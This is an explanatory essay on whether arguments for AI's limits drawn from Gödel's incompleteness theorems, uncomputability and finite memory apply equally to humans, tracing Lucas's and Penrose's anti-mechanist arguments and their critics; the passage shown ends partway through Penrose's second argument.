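# Arguments about the limits of AI that apply equally to humans

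## What it means for an argument to prove too much

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms of the usual kind settles every question about whole numbers. Five years later Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, working independently, proved that no mechanical procedure can sort all the provable formulas of logic from the unprovable ones. People have drawn conclusions about artificial intelligence (AI) from such theorems almost since the first computers. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. More recent authors have argued from uncomputability that language models, the systems behind chatbots, must sometimes present falsehoods as fact. Other arguments start only from the fact that a computer has finite memory. People have concluded from these various arguments that AI can never be reliable, or never understand mathematics,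 or never match human thought.

Philosophers say an argument *proves too much* when its reasoning, if good, would also establish something plainly false. A common reply to arguments about the limits of AI is that many of them, if they worked, would apply to people too, since brains are also finite and people also make mistakes. If an argument about computers would also show that no mathematician has ever understood arithmetic, something is wrong with it.

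### Gaunilo's island

The classic case comes from the eleventh century, when Anselm, a monk and later Archbishop of Canterbury, offered a proof that God exists. Another monk, Gaunilo of Marmoutier, answered him around 1079, according to *Anselm's debate with Gaunilo*.

*Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks, 2005) compares Anselm's argument for God's existence with Gaunilo's response. Anselm defines God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argues that if God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, because we can conceive of God existing in reality, and existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone. Nothing greater than God can be conceived, so God cannot exist only in the mind. Gaunilo applied the same reasoning to a "Lost Island", richer and more delightful than every other land. If "God" is replaced with "the Lost Island" and "nothing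 greater" with "no greater island", the steps are otherwise unchanged, so the same reasoning would prove that the Lost Island exists. Gaunilo thought it would be foolish to offer or accept such a proof.

Speaks points out that a reader who accepts the parody knows that Anselm's argument fails somewhere, but not where. Anselm's defender can respond by finding a difference between the cases. He might say, for instance, that the idea of a greatest possible island is incoherent while the idea of a greatest possible being is not.

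In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi found that very little had been written about the charge since the nineteenth century, and distinguished three meanings. If the critic accepts that the argument is valid, the charge means that a premise is false. If the critic accepts the premises, it means that the form is invalid. If the argument offers only some support for its conclusion, it means that the support is inconclusive, because a parallel argument has an implausible conclusion. Arguments about the limits of AI are mostly valid once someone writes out the missing steps, so the problem is usually a premise.

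If someone tells you that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Proving Too Much* (2013), you can answer that nobody can disprove Bigfoot either. Alexander likes this kind of reply because it quickly disposes of a complicated argument without sorting through its assumptions. For the same reason, people learn little about those assumptions from it, and in arguments about AI the assumptions are often the interesting part.

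### The substitution test

Most of the arguments about AI fit one scheme:

1. Every machine has property P.
2. Anything with P is subject to limit L.
3. Anything subject to L is unreliable (or lacks understanding).
4. So every machine is unreliable (or lacks understanding).

Only the first premise mentions machines. The second and third apply to anything, so if people also have P, they imply that every human is unreliable. The *substitution test* is to replace "machine" with "human" in the argument and see which premise, if any, fails.

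One could argue that no machine understands multiplication because every machine has finite memory, anything with finite memory will meet multiplications too long for it to carry out, and anything that cannot carry out some multiplications does not understand multiplication. But a schoolteacher also has finite memory and a finite life, so there are multiplications she cannot carry out either, and she understands multiplication perfectly well. Her case makes it easy to see that the last premise is false. The limit is real for both her and the machine, but it doesn't show that either fails to understand multiplication.

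Other arguments survive the test because P is false of people. For example, an engineer can copy a program exactly onto ten thousand computers, repeating any mistake in it on each one, but nobody can copy a doctor. An argument based on copying may therefore identify a *separating limit*, which is a limit that applies to AI systems but not to people and affects the task in question.

Some limits apply to both humans and AI and do real damage. A clerk who adds long columns of figures will sometimes make mistakes, and a language model that adds without a calculator may too. Accountants adopted double-entry bookkeeping centuries ago to deal with this problem. Since both can make mistakes, pointing out that the model does is no reason to prefer the clerk. Someone has to count the errors each makes to find out which is more accurate.

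"Reliable" may also mean "never wrong about anything". In that sense no machine, person or institution is reliable, but hardly anyone uses the word that way when talking about a surgeon or a bridge. Turing made the point about intelligence in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

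Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) himself applied something close to the substitution test to what he called the Mathematical Objection. Any digital computer that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some wrongly or never answer them, and according to the objection, the human intellect has no such limitation. Turing replied that people had merely asserted this about the human intellect, "without any sort of proof". He did not think this quite settled the matter, because a person who catches a machine in a wrong answer does feel superior. But he wrote that people often give wrong answers too, and that the person has beaten only one machine, while another may get the same question right.

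An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion. For example, "all large cities are in France, so Paris is in France" is a bad argument for a true conclusion. So even if an argument against AI's reliability fails the test, that does not show that AI is reliable. Showing that a particular system is reliable takes separate evidence, most obviously measurements of that system. In *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gwern quotes a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* between *invalidating* an argument, which means finding the step that fails, and *countering* it, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion. The substitution test helps with invalidating. Someone whose argument fails the test can look for a narrower one, as a commenter under Alexander's essay advised.

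The defender can also accept the consequence. Gwern's title comes from the saying that one man's *modus ponens* is another man's *modus tollens*. Two people agree that if A then B; one believes A and concludes B, while the other disbelieves B and concludes that A is false. For example, if it is wrong to eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer, then it is presumably wrong to eat pigs. One reader gives up pork, and another decides that eating dogs is acceptable. Similarly, someone convinced that finite memory excludes understanding may reply that the schoolteacher doesn't understand multiplication either. This reply is consistent, but it requires the defender to be surer of an abstract premise about memory than of the teacher's grasp of her subject. It also gives up the contrast between machines and people, which was normally the reason for making the argument.

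The critic should be careful too, because rejecting a premise whenever the conclusion is unwelcome can, as Gwern warns, become a licence for fanaticism. The claim that people are reliable is also open to question, since it is true only of some people on some tasks.

### The theorems

Many of the arguments take their limit L from mathematical logic, and loose statements of the theorems cause a good deal of the trouble.

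A *formal system* is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For example, suppose a system's statements have the form "n is odd" or "n is not odd", where n is a positive whole number. It has one axiom, "1 is odd", and one rule, which lets you derive "n + 2 is odd" from "n is odd". Applying the rule three times gives "7 is odd", and someone who didn't know what "odd" means could check that derivation.

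A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. The tiny system is both. Adding the axiom "7 is not odd" makes it inconsistent. Adding "4 is odd" instead makes it unsound but leaves it consistent, because it never proves that any number is not odd. Consistency is therefore the weaker property, and a consistent system can prove many false statements.

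The tiny system is also incomplete, since it proves neither "2 is odd" nor "2 is not odd". With the added axiom "2 is not odd" and a matching rule for adding two, it can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Gödel found that richer systems cannot be made complete in this way.

His *first incompleteness theorem*, in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, applies to any consistent formal system F in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. There are statements in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's proof constructs one. He assigned a code number to every formula and every derivation, which turns claims about what F proves into claims about numbers, and F can express those. He then built an arithmetical sentence G, the *Gödel sentence* of F, for which F proves this equivalence:

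G if and only if F does not prove G.

Suppose that F proved G. Then a derivation of G would exist, and F is strong enough to confirm any derivation that exists, so F would prove that it proves G. By the equivalence, F would also prove the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G. But G is true exactly when F does not prove it, so G is true. (To show that F does not prove the negation of G either, one needs a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, or else a modified sentence that J. Barkley Rosser devised in 1936.)

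G is known to be true only if F is known to be consistent, so someone who cannot tell whether F is consistent is not entitled to assert G. G is also unprovable only in F. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line, though the larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Goodstein's theorem is a less artificial example. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach zero, though many grow enormously at first. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove this theorem. Gödel's theorem does not apply to some theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and elementary Euclidean geometry, both of which are complete.

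By the *second incompleteness theorem*, a consistent system with a little more arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning of the first theorem can be carried out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, and it does not. Peano arithmetic, for example, cannot prove its own consistency, but Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic does not contain.

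Church and Turing needed an exact account of mechanical procedure. The informal notion is an *effective method*, a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, and without insight, to reach the result in finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. Turing replaced this informal notion with an imaginary device, the *Turing machine*. It has an unlimited tape of squares, a scanner that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table that specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a Turing machine moves right until it reaches a blank square, writes a stroke there and stops.

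The *Church-Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. For example, if a clerk can divide by the rules of long division, some Turing machine can too. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Turing argued for the thesis by listing what such a person does: take in a limited number of symbols at a glance, pass through a limited number of states of mind, and change one symbol at a time. An older version of the entry quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's summary, "These machines are humans who calculate." If the thesis is true and no Turing machine can do a task, then no person can do it by rote, but the thesis leaves open whether people can do it some other way.

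A problem is *computable* if some program that always finishes works out the answer. The *halting problem* is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the run ever stops. A program that prints "hello" and ends is an easy case, and so is one that counts upward forever. Writers usually credit the problem to Turing, though Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s. No single program solves it, and the proof, of which Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, gives a version, is short:

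- Suppose that a program H always finishes and always outputs the right verdict, "stops" or "runs forever", on any program and input.
- Write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to get the verdict on that program running on its own text, and does the reverse. On the verdict "stops", D loops forever; on "runs forever", D stops.
- Run D on its own text. If H's verdict is "stops", D runs forever. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such H.

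The argument does not depend on what H is made of, so a human forecaster who must announce each forecast to a contrarian, who then does the opposite, will do no better than H.

*Rice's theorem*, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends the result from stopping to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. It applies to any property that depends on what a program computes rather than on its text, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. No program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is "outputs 0 on every input". Given a program p and an input x, write a new program q that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then outputs 0. If p stops on x, q outputs 0 on every input. If p never stops, q outputs nothing. A perfect checker for "outputs 0 on every input" would therefore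 solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. A checker for "has fewer than a hundred lines" is easy to write, because that is a property of the text. Rice's theorem also covers the question Turing used in 1950, whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything.

### Every case and this case

The halting theorem establishes that for every method there is a case on which it fails. People easily mistake this for the much stronger, false claim that there is a case on which every method fails. For any one program and input, the right verdict is either "stops" or "runs forever", so if one program always prints "stops" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is right about that case. The difficulty is knowing which, and sometimes people find out. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers x, y and z, and an exponent n greater than 2, such that xⁿ + yⁿ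 = zⁿ, and stop if it finds any. For some 350 years nobody knew whether such a program would stop. Then Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, which showed that it runs forever.

The halting theorem is a *worst-case result*, meaning it proves that some instance defeats a method but not how often such instances occur. The program D was built from H's own code to defeat H, and payroll software does not look much like it. A claim about typical cases would have to specify where the cases come from and what share of them go wrong, and the theorem specifies neither. The theorem also allows a checker that outputs "stops" for programs without loops or self-calls, "runs forever" for a few obvious endless loops, and "don't know" for the rest. Such a checker is never wrong, though it sometimes gives no verdict. The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct verdict on every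 program.

Zhang faces the same gap in hoping that uncomputability might one day protect secrets from AI codebreakers. Zhang concedes that the lack of a general solver does not make any actual cipher safe. An attacker needs to solve only the instances that people use. The encryption scheme that Zhang sketches relies instead on an ordinary unproved assumption, that certain quadratic equations are hard to solve. A worst-case theorem is not evidence that AI will usually fail at codebreaking or any other task.

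### Whether human thought is computable

In arguments that start from uncomputability, P is roughly "does nothing that a Turing machine could not do". If this is true of human thought, the theorems apply directly to people, and the argument still works when people are substituted for AI. If it is false, the first premise fails for people, and the limit may apply to AI but not to them.

The Church-Turing thesis does not settle whether a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, although many writers have assumed that it does. The philosopher John Searle, for one, thought the thesis implied that a computer could. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this does not follow, because the thesis concerns calculation by rote. It remains an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

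So neither side can assume its answer. Still, someone who exempts people from the theorems has to show more than that human thought is uncomputable. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable too, but it doesn't help predict which programs stop. They have to show that people can reliably do what the theorem rules out for machines, such as telling which formal systems are consistent. How well people have done at such tasks is evidence for or against that claim. The question of whether people are exempt doesn't arise when P is "has finite memory" or "sometimes makes mistakes", because people have P whatever neuroscience finds.

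## Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

The best-known attempt to exempt people from Gödel's theorem is that of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. Gödel himself had drawn a more guarded conclusion in a 1951 lecture, and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived Lucas's argument in two books. Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, was attacking *mechanism*, the view that the mind is a machine working by definite rules. Written out in steps, his argument is:

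1. Whatever a machine can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, the formal system of such a machine has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A human being can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the mind can do something that this machine cannot, and is not this machine.
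6. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

For the first premise, Lucas reasoned that a machine has finitely many parts, and so a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If you write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, a record of the machine's run becomes a formal proof. He also allowed for a machine that chooses its next step by chance, for example by counting how many radium atoms had disintegrated in the past half-minute. But it could choose only among valid steps, so whatever it produced would still be a theorem of the system.

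Lucas needed to find only one thing that a mind can do and a machine cannot, because that would be enough to show that minds are not machines. He allowed that a machine might do better than people in nearly every respect, and he admitted that the question on which it fails is trivial. The substitution test cannot refute this argument until we check its fourth premise, which is that people escape the limit.

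### What a person can prove about the Gödel sentence

Take Peano arithmetic, PA for short, and imagine a machine that prints its theorems one after another forever. Let G be the Gödel sentence of PA. Let Con(PA) be the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of PA, roughly "no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from these axioms". Someone who has followed Gödel's proof can establish this:

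Con(PA) → G

In words, if PA is consistent, then G is true. PA proves this conditional, so the machine will eventually print it, and the person has no advantage so far. Lucas (2003) sets out the same formula in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he first read at a conference in 1990, and agrees that PA proves it.

Deriving G from the conditional requires Con(PA), which the machine cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. A person can offer good reasons for believing Con(PA): the axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers, nobody has ever derived a contradiction from them, and Gentzen proved their consistency by other means. A person who accepts G for these reasons knows something that the machine never prints. So Lucas's conclusion is correct for this machine, but no mechanist thinks that a mathematician is a device for printing theorems of PA. The person's extra knowledge came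 from the reasons for believing Con(PA), and other machines can have it too. For example, a machine that prints the theorems of standard set theory will print both Con(PA) and G.

Adding G to PA as an axiom gives a new system, PA₁, which has its own Gödel sentence, G₁. As before, both PA₁ and the person can prove "if PA₁ is consistent, then G₁", but PA₁ does not prove that it is consistent.

The person therefore needs a reason to think that PA₁ is consistent. The consistency of PA is not quite enough, because some consistent systems prove the negation of their own Gödel sentence, and adding the sentence to one of those produces a contradiction. Someone who believes that PA is sound can do better:

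- The axioms of PA are true, so PA is consistent, so G is true.
- So all the axioms of PA₁ are true, and PA₁ is consistent.
- So G₁ is true.

The same reasoning gives G₂, G₃ and so on, and a short program can add them all. Lucas called this addition a "Goedelizing operator". The system with these infinitely many axioms still has a Gödel sentence, which the mechanist can add in turn. The series continues into the transfinite ordinals, which mathematicians use to keep counting after infinitely many steps. Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can name all the ordinals the series would need, so now and then someone has to think of a new way to continue. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, suggested that people might run out of ideas too. Lucas correctly replied that this assumes people share the machine's limits, which is the point in dispute, but he has no proof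 that people never run out of ideas.

Repeatedly adding Gödel sentences helps neither side. The mechanist never reaches a machine without a Gödel sentence, and Lucas must know that each new system is consistent before he can assert its Gödel sentence, which the repetition does not establish. In the series that begins with PA, he can rely on his confidence in PA. But his argument must also apply to a machine that matches everything he can do in mathematics, including adding Gödel sentences, and he has no similar basis for believing that machine is consistent.

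The sixth step has a further difficulty, which the philosopher Judson Webb put as a dilemma. If Lucas has a definite method for defeating every machine, a machine can carry it out. If he has no such method, it is unclear how he knows that he will always succeed. Lucas answered that a person can get the hang of the argument and see that it will always apply, without being able to write a program for it. This is believable for writing down the Gödel sentence, which is routine, but much less believable for finding out whether the system is consistent.

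An inconsistent system's Gödel sentence is false, because the system proves everything and the sentence is true only if the system does not prove it. So someone who asserts Gödel sentences without checking for consistency will sometimes assert falsehoods, and people have a mixed record at checking. Gottlob Frege trusted the system he had based arithmetic on until June 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing how to derive a contradiction in it. In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) quotes a critic, the logician Martin Davis, who listed great logicians who had proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent: Frege, Haskell Curry, Church, W. V. Quine, and Rosser, who had improved Gödel's own theorem.

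### Who vouches for the machine?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem of consistency when Lucas first tried the argument on him, in a bar in Princeton, and he published the objection in 1960. As Lucas reports it, Putnam accused him of sliding from the first of these statements to the second:

- I can see that, if the machine is consistent, G is true.
- If the machine is consistent, I can see that G is true.

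Gödel's proof lets Lucas see that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true. He needs a different claim, that if the machine is consistent, he can see that G is true, and this does not follow. Suppose that a coin is lying under a cup and you have bet on heads. You can see that if the coin is heads up, you have won, but even if it is heads up, you can't see that you have won, because the cup is in the way. The statistician I. J. Good, who also wrote against Lucas, included the condition in his summary of the theorem in *Human and Machine Logic* (2003), where he wrote that a man who has understood Gödel will believe G "if he believes the system is consistent". Believing G and believing that the system is consistent are nearly the same. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020) describes the Gödel sentence as a natural way to write "this system is consistent" in the language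 of arithmetic.

Lucas replied that his argument is a dialogue. The mechanist must first produce a definite machine, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. In 1990 he compared the procedure to an examination in two stages. Lucas first asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and fails the preliminary examination. If it cannot, it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove everything. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and Lucas can say that it is true, which the machine cannot do.

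This works if the mechanist knows whether the system is consistent. Often he won't, because no method can determine this for every system, as the logician Hao Wang objected. Lucas replied that a mechanist who doesn't know should find out before expecting to be taken seriously. Failing that, Lucas said, one could imagine putting the question to the Prince of Darkness.

The mechanist claims only that some machine matches the mind. That can be true even if nobody knows which machine it is, just as everyone has a definite number of hairs on their head even though nobody knows the number. Lucas also relies on outside help, since he wrote in 1990 that the machine's consistency rests on the mechanist's word and not on the mind's mathematical ability. In that case, someone could give the machine the same assurance, and it would derive G, because it has already proved that G follows from its consistency.

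Lucas would say that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine. Perhaps it is, but Lucas has also learned something from the mechanist and still counts as the same mind, so it is hard to see why being told something should disqualify the machine. The better-informed machine has a new Gödel sentence, but Lucas would need a new assurance that the machine is consistent before he could assert that sentence.

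The philosopher Paul Benacerraf developed the point about the unknown machine in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he objected that you have to understand a formal system well to write down its Gödel sentence. Logicians understand the system of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* well enough, but a system that captured a human mind might be far too complicated to understand that well. So Lucas can establish at most that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend its specification.

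Lucas answered that he could get help. Michael Dummett had suggested at the original talk, in Oxford in 1959, that other mathematicians would help him, and by 1996 Lucas was adding that computers could too. Computers could help him write down the Gödel sentence, but they might not be able to determine whether the system was consistent, which is harder.

Lucas also thought that mechanism has no content unless the mechanist says which machine he means. He asked why, if someone hands you a black box and tells you not to look inside, you should think it contains a machine at all. But people can have evidence for a mechanism before they know its details. Biologists had good evidence that something physical carries heredity long before anyone could read a genome. Similarly, neuroscientists might find that every brain cell works by computable rules even if no one could write out the whole program.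 In *Satan stultified*, his direct reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) granted that his argument needs some philosophical premises in addition to the mathematics.

Putnam later made a related point in a book review, which Lucas quotes. Putnam distinguished the ordinary statement that mathematicians' methods never lead to contradictions from Con(S), a very complicated statement about numbers, where S is a formal system that supposedly captures those methods. Lucas answered that the two statements must be connected, or people would not use the word "consistent" for both. They are connected, but only someone who knows that S is the right system can infer one from the other. So a person might be justified in thinking himself consistent without knowing that Con(S) expresses the same thing.

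### Mistakes by people and machines

Turing had answered a similar argument before Lucas published his. In a February 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), he considered a machine meant to distinguish the provable formulas of a logical system from the unprovable ones. Such a machine must sometimes fail to give an answer. According to the argument, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision about any formula.

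Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could be made to give occasional wrong answers instead of no answer. A mathematician also makes blunders when trying out new techniques, but people tend to overlook these and give him another chance. Turing remarked that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He added that the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine may display if it is not expected to be infallible.

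In a report the following year, Turing gave an example. According to a well-known story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss was asked at school to add up a series of numbers, something like 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and immediately wrote down the total, 483. Presumably he saw that the numbers rise in equal steps, so he could add the first to the last and multiply by half the number of terms, giving 69 × 7 = 483. Turing imagined the teacher setting several such sums and then one that begins 23 + 34 + 45 but has 112 as its ninth term instead of the expected 111. Gauss might use his shortcut and get it wrong, while duller children, adding one number at a time, would probably not make that mistake.

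Later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing remarks that a person triumphs over only one machine at a time. Lucas rightly replied that he was asking whether any single machine could do everything a mind can, not matching one mind against all machines together. The point about human error is harder for him to answer. If people are inconsistent, an inconsistent machine might match them, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent machine can prove.

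Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunctioning of a machine. When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they take something back. A person who really worked by inconsistent rules would be willing to assert anything, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. From "it is raining" you can derive "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and adding "it is not raining" then lets you derive "the moon is made of cheese". People do not talk like that, and others conclude that anyone who does has lost their mind.

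*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* distinguishes two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* happens when a fault makes a machine depart from its design. An *error of conclusion* happens when the machine produces a false statement, which it may do while working exactly as designed. For example, a machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes generalise wrongly. Lucas treats human contradictions as errors of functioning, and some are, such as slips made by tired people. But Frege arrived at a contradiction by accepting a plausible axiom and reasoning from it with great care. A machine that matched him would also arrive at a contradiction while working normally.

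A machine can correct its errors too. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine still follows rules when it revises its axioms, so Gödel's method applies to it as to any other.

This is less clear than Lucas thought. Gödel's theorem applies to a set of theorems that some program can list. A program can list everything that Rogers's machine asserts, but that list includes statements the machine later withdrew, so it may be inconsistent. A fairer record would contain only the statements that the machine asserts and never withdraws. In general, no program can list those, because the machine may still withdraw a statement later.

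A machine of this kind can settle on a set of statements that is both consistent and complete. If PA is consistent, the machine can start from its axioms and go through the sentences of arithmetic in order. It accepts each sentence unless it has found that the sentence contradicts the axioms or its choices about earlier sentences, in which case it accepts the negation. It keeps searching for contradictions and revises its choices when it finds one. Its choice about the first sentence changes at most once, after which its choice about the second can change at most once more, and so on, so its choice about each sentence eventually stops changing.

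Some of the verdicts will be false, since no procedure of this sort arrives at exactly the truths of arithmetic. Lucas wrote that such a machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence, and that a machine liable to do that would be no model for the human mind. But people have also accepted false mathematical statements, and nobody has shown that they would find all their mistakes given unlimited time.

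Lucas had a stronger objection to a cruder design, in which a machine that has proved both a statement and its negation keeps the one with the shorter proof. He called this special pleading, because the machine would go on using the axioms that led to the contradiction, whereas a reasonable person would give them up. But a programmer can make a machine give them up too. In 1990 Lucas wrote that any plausible model of the mind would constantly check for contradictions and try to revise its axioms when it found one. So the ability to correct errors does not separate people from machines.

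The mind might also be an inconsistent machine whose inconsistency is too deep to be found within a lifetime. In practice, such a machine would be as selective about its assertions as anyone else. Lucas admitted that his argument "can avail us nothing" against this position, but he argued that mechanists who accept it have abandoned rational argument and so cannot argue for mechanism either. That seems too pessimistic, because mathematicians reasoned with an inconsistent notion of set before Russell discovered the contradiction, and most of their results survived the repairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

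Lucas made a better point when he observed that knowing something does not require being infallible about it. People have ample reason to say they know arithmetic is consistent, even though they might be wrong. But by the same standard, a machine can report that Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent because no one has found a contradiction in more than a century. It does not have to derive this from the axioms. Lucas accepts informal evidence from the person but requires a formal proof from the machine.

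Lucas could reply that if the machine makes such reports by rule, they are theorems of a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. But a person would need grounds for thinking the larger system is consistent to assert that sentence, and a system that includes well-supported guesses is more likely than Peano arithmetic to contain a contradiction.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He did not maintain that mechanism is true, but he did not believe that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. He offered a trick of his own:

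Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts Whiteley's sentence, which states that Lucas cannot consistently assert it, he contradicts himself. To stay consistent, he must not assert it, and in that case it is true. Whiteley can assert it consistently, and so can a machine. By Lucas's reasoning, there is therefore a truth that a machine can produce and Lucas cannot.

Lucas is stuck because the sentence is about him, and Whiteley would be stuck in the same way if the sentence named him, so nobody concludes from this that Lucas has an inferior mind. A Gödel sentence is likewise about the particular system it was built for, and other systems can prove it easily.

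The parallel is imperfect because a Gödel sentence is about whole numbers, while Whiteley's sentence refers to itself in ordinary English, much like "this statement is untrue". Lucas thought one could dismiss that last statement as viciously self-referential, and he might say the same about Whiteley's. Philosophers have argued on both sides, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But if Whiteley's sentence is meaningful, being unable to assert a truth about yourself that others can assert is not a sign that you are a machine.

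In 1996 Lucas complained that most of his critics had not read him carefully and were refuting claims he had never made, in particular that the mind is better than all computers put together. His complaint is fair about some of them. Lucas considers machines one at a time, so a critic who replies only that a second machine can prove the first machine's Gödel sentence has not answered him. Putnam's objection, however, does address the argument Lucas made.

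Lucas also took some encouragement from his critics' disagreement about where he went wrong. But an argument can be unsound even if critics disagree about where it fails. Philosophers have disagreed for more than nine hundred years about where Anselm's proof goes wrong, although the same reasoning would prove that the Lost Island exists. Lucas's critics also agreed about much, since Putnam, Rogers and Wang all asked how he could tell that the machine was consistent.

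## Penrose's revision and Gödel's own disjunction

Lucas never found a good way to establish that a machine matching his own mind would be consistent. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, tried to avoid the need for one. He learned the details of Gödel's theorem from a logic course he attended as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. Until then, Penrose (1996) recalled, his views had been close to what people now call strong AI, and he had worried that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. He was relieved to find that the theorem does not imply this. He concluded instead that people can go beyond any system of rules that they have reason to trust. He defended this conclusion in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which contains two arguments that no computer could reproduce mathematical understanding.

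### Algorithms that nobody can know to be sound

Penrose's first argument is about statements that a particular computation never stops. He calls these *P-sentences*. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, because it amounts to the claim that a search for a counterexample never stops.

Suppose that mathematicians establish P-sentences by following an algorithm A. Given a program and an input, A stops only when it has established that the program runs forever on that input, and A is sound if it is never wrong about this. Number all the programs that take one number as input. Then:

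- One of those programs takes a number n and runs A on the question of whether program n runs forever on input n. Let its number be k.
- Running program k on input k therefore means running A on the question of whether program k runs forever on input k.
- If A stopped, it would have certified that this run never stops, although the run is A's own and has just stopped. A would be unsound.
- So if A is sound, the run never stops, and A never certifies that fact.

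Someone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn that program k runs forever on input k, which A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) accepted this much. But the conclusion is just as true of machines, since a robot that reasoned only by a sound algorithm could not establish that the algorithm was sound either. So a mechanist can say that human reasoning follows some sound system F and that people cannot tell that F is sound. Their inability to tell would hardly be surprising if F were as complicated as a brain.

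Penrose thought this position was untenable. If F consists of axioms and rules, he argued, we should be able to see that each axiom is true, and we would not rely on rules we found fundamentally dubious. We could then check F piece by piece. Chalmers replied that a program simulating a brain has no recognisable axioms. It takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians know how to convert such a program into a system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the original program, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

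In his reply, Penrose explained that he considered such an algorithm very far-fetched, though not impossible. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond standard set theory, and he argued that skill at set theory would have given our remote ancestors no advantage. He suggested that natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he took to be non-computational. But natural selection could equally have favoured a general capacity that is computational, which people could have applied to mathematics later, so our ancestors' lack of interest in set theory is not evidence for either view.

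### Supposing that I am F

The second argument comes near the end of a long chapter, and Chalmers thought that most commentators had missed it. He also thought it much better than the first, because nobody has to inspect F. In a simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that the formal system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
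3. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". On this supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. But I have just derived it, using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ can prove it after all.
7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

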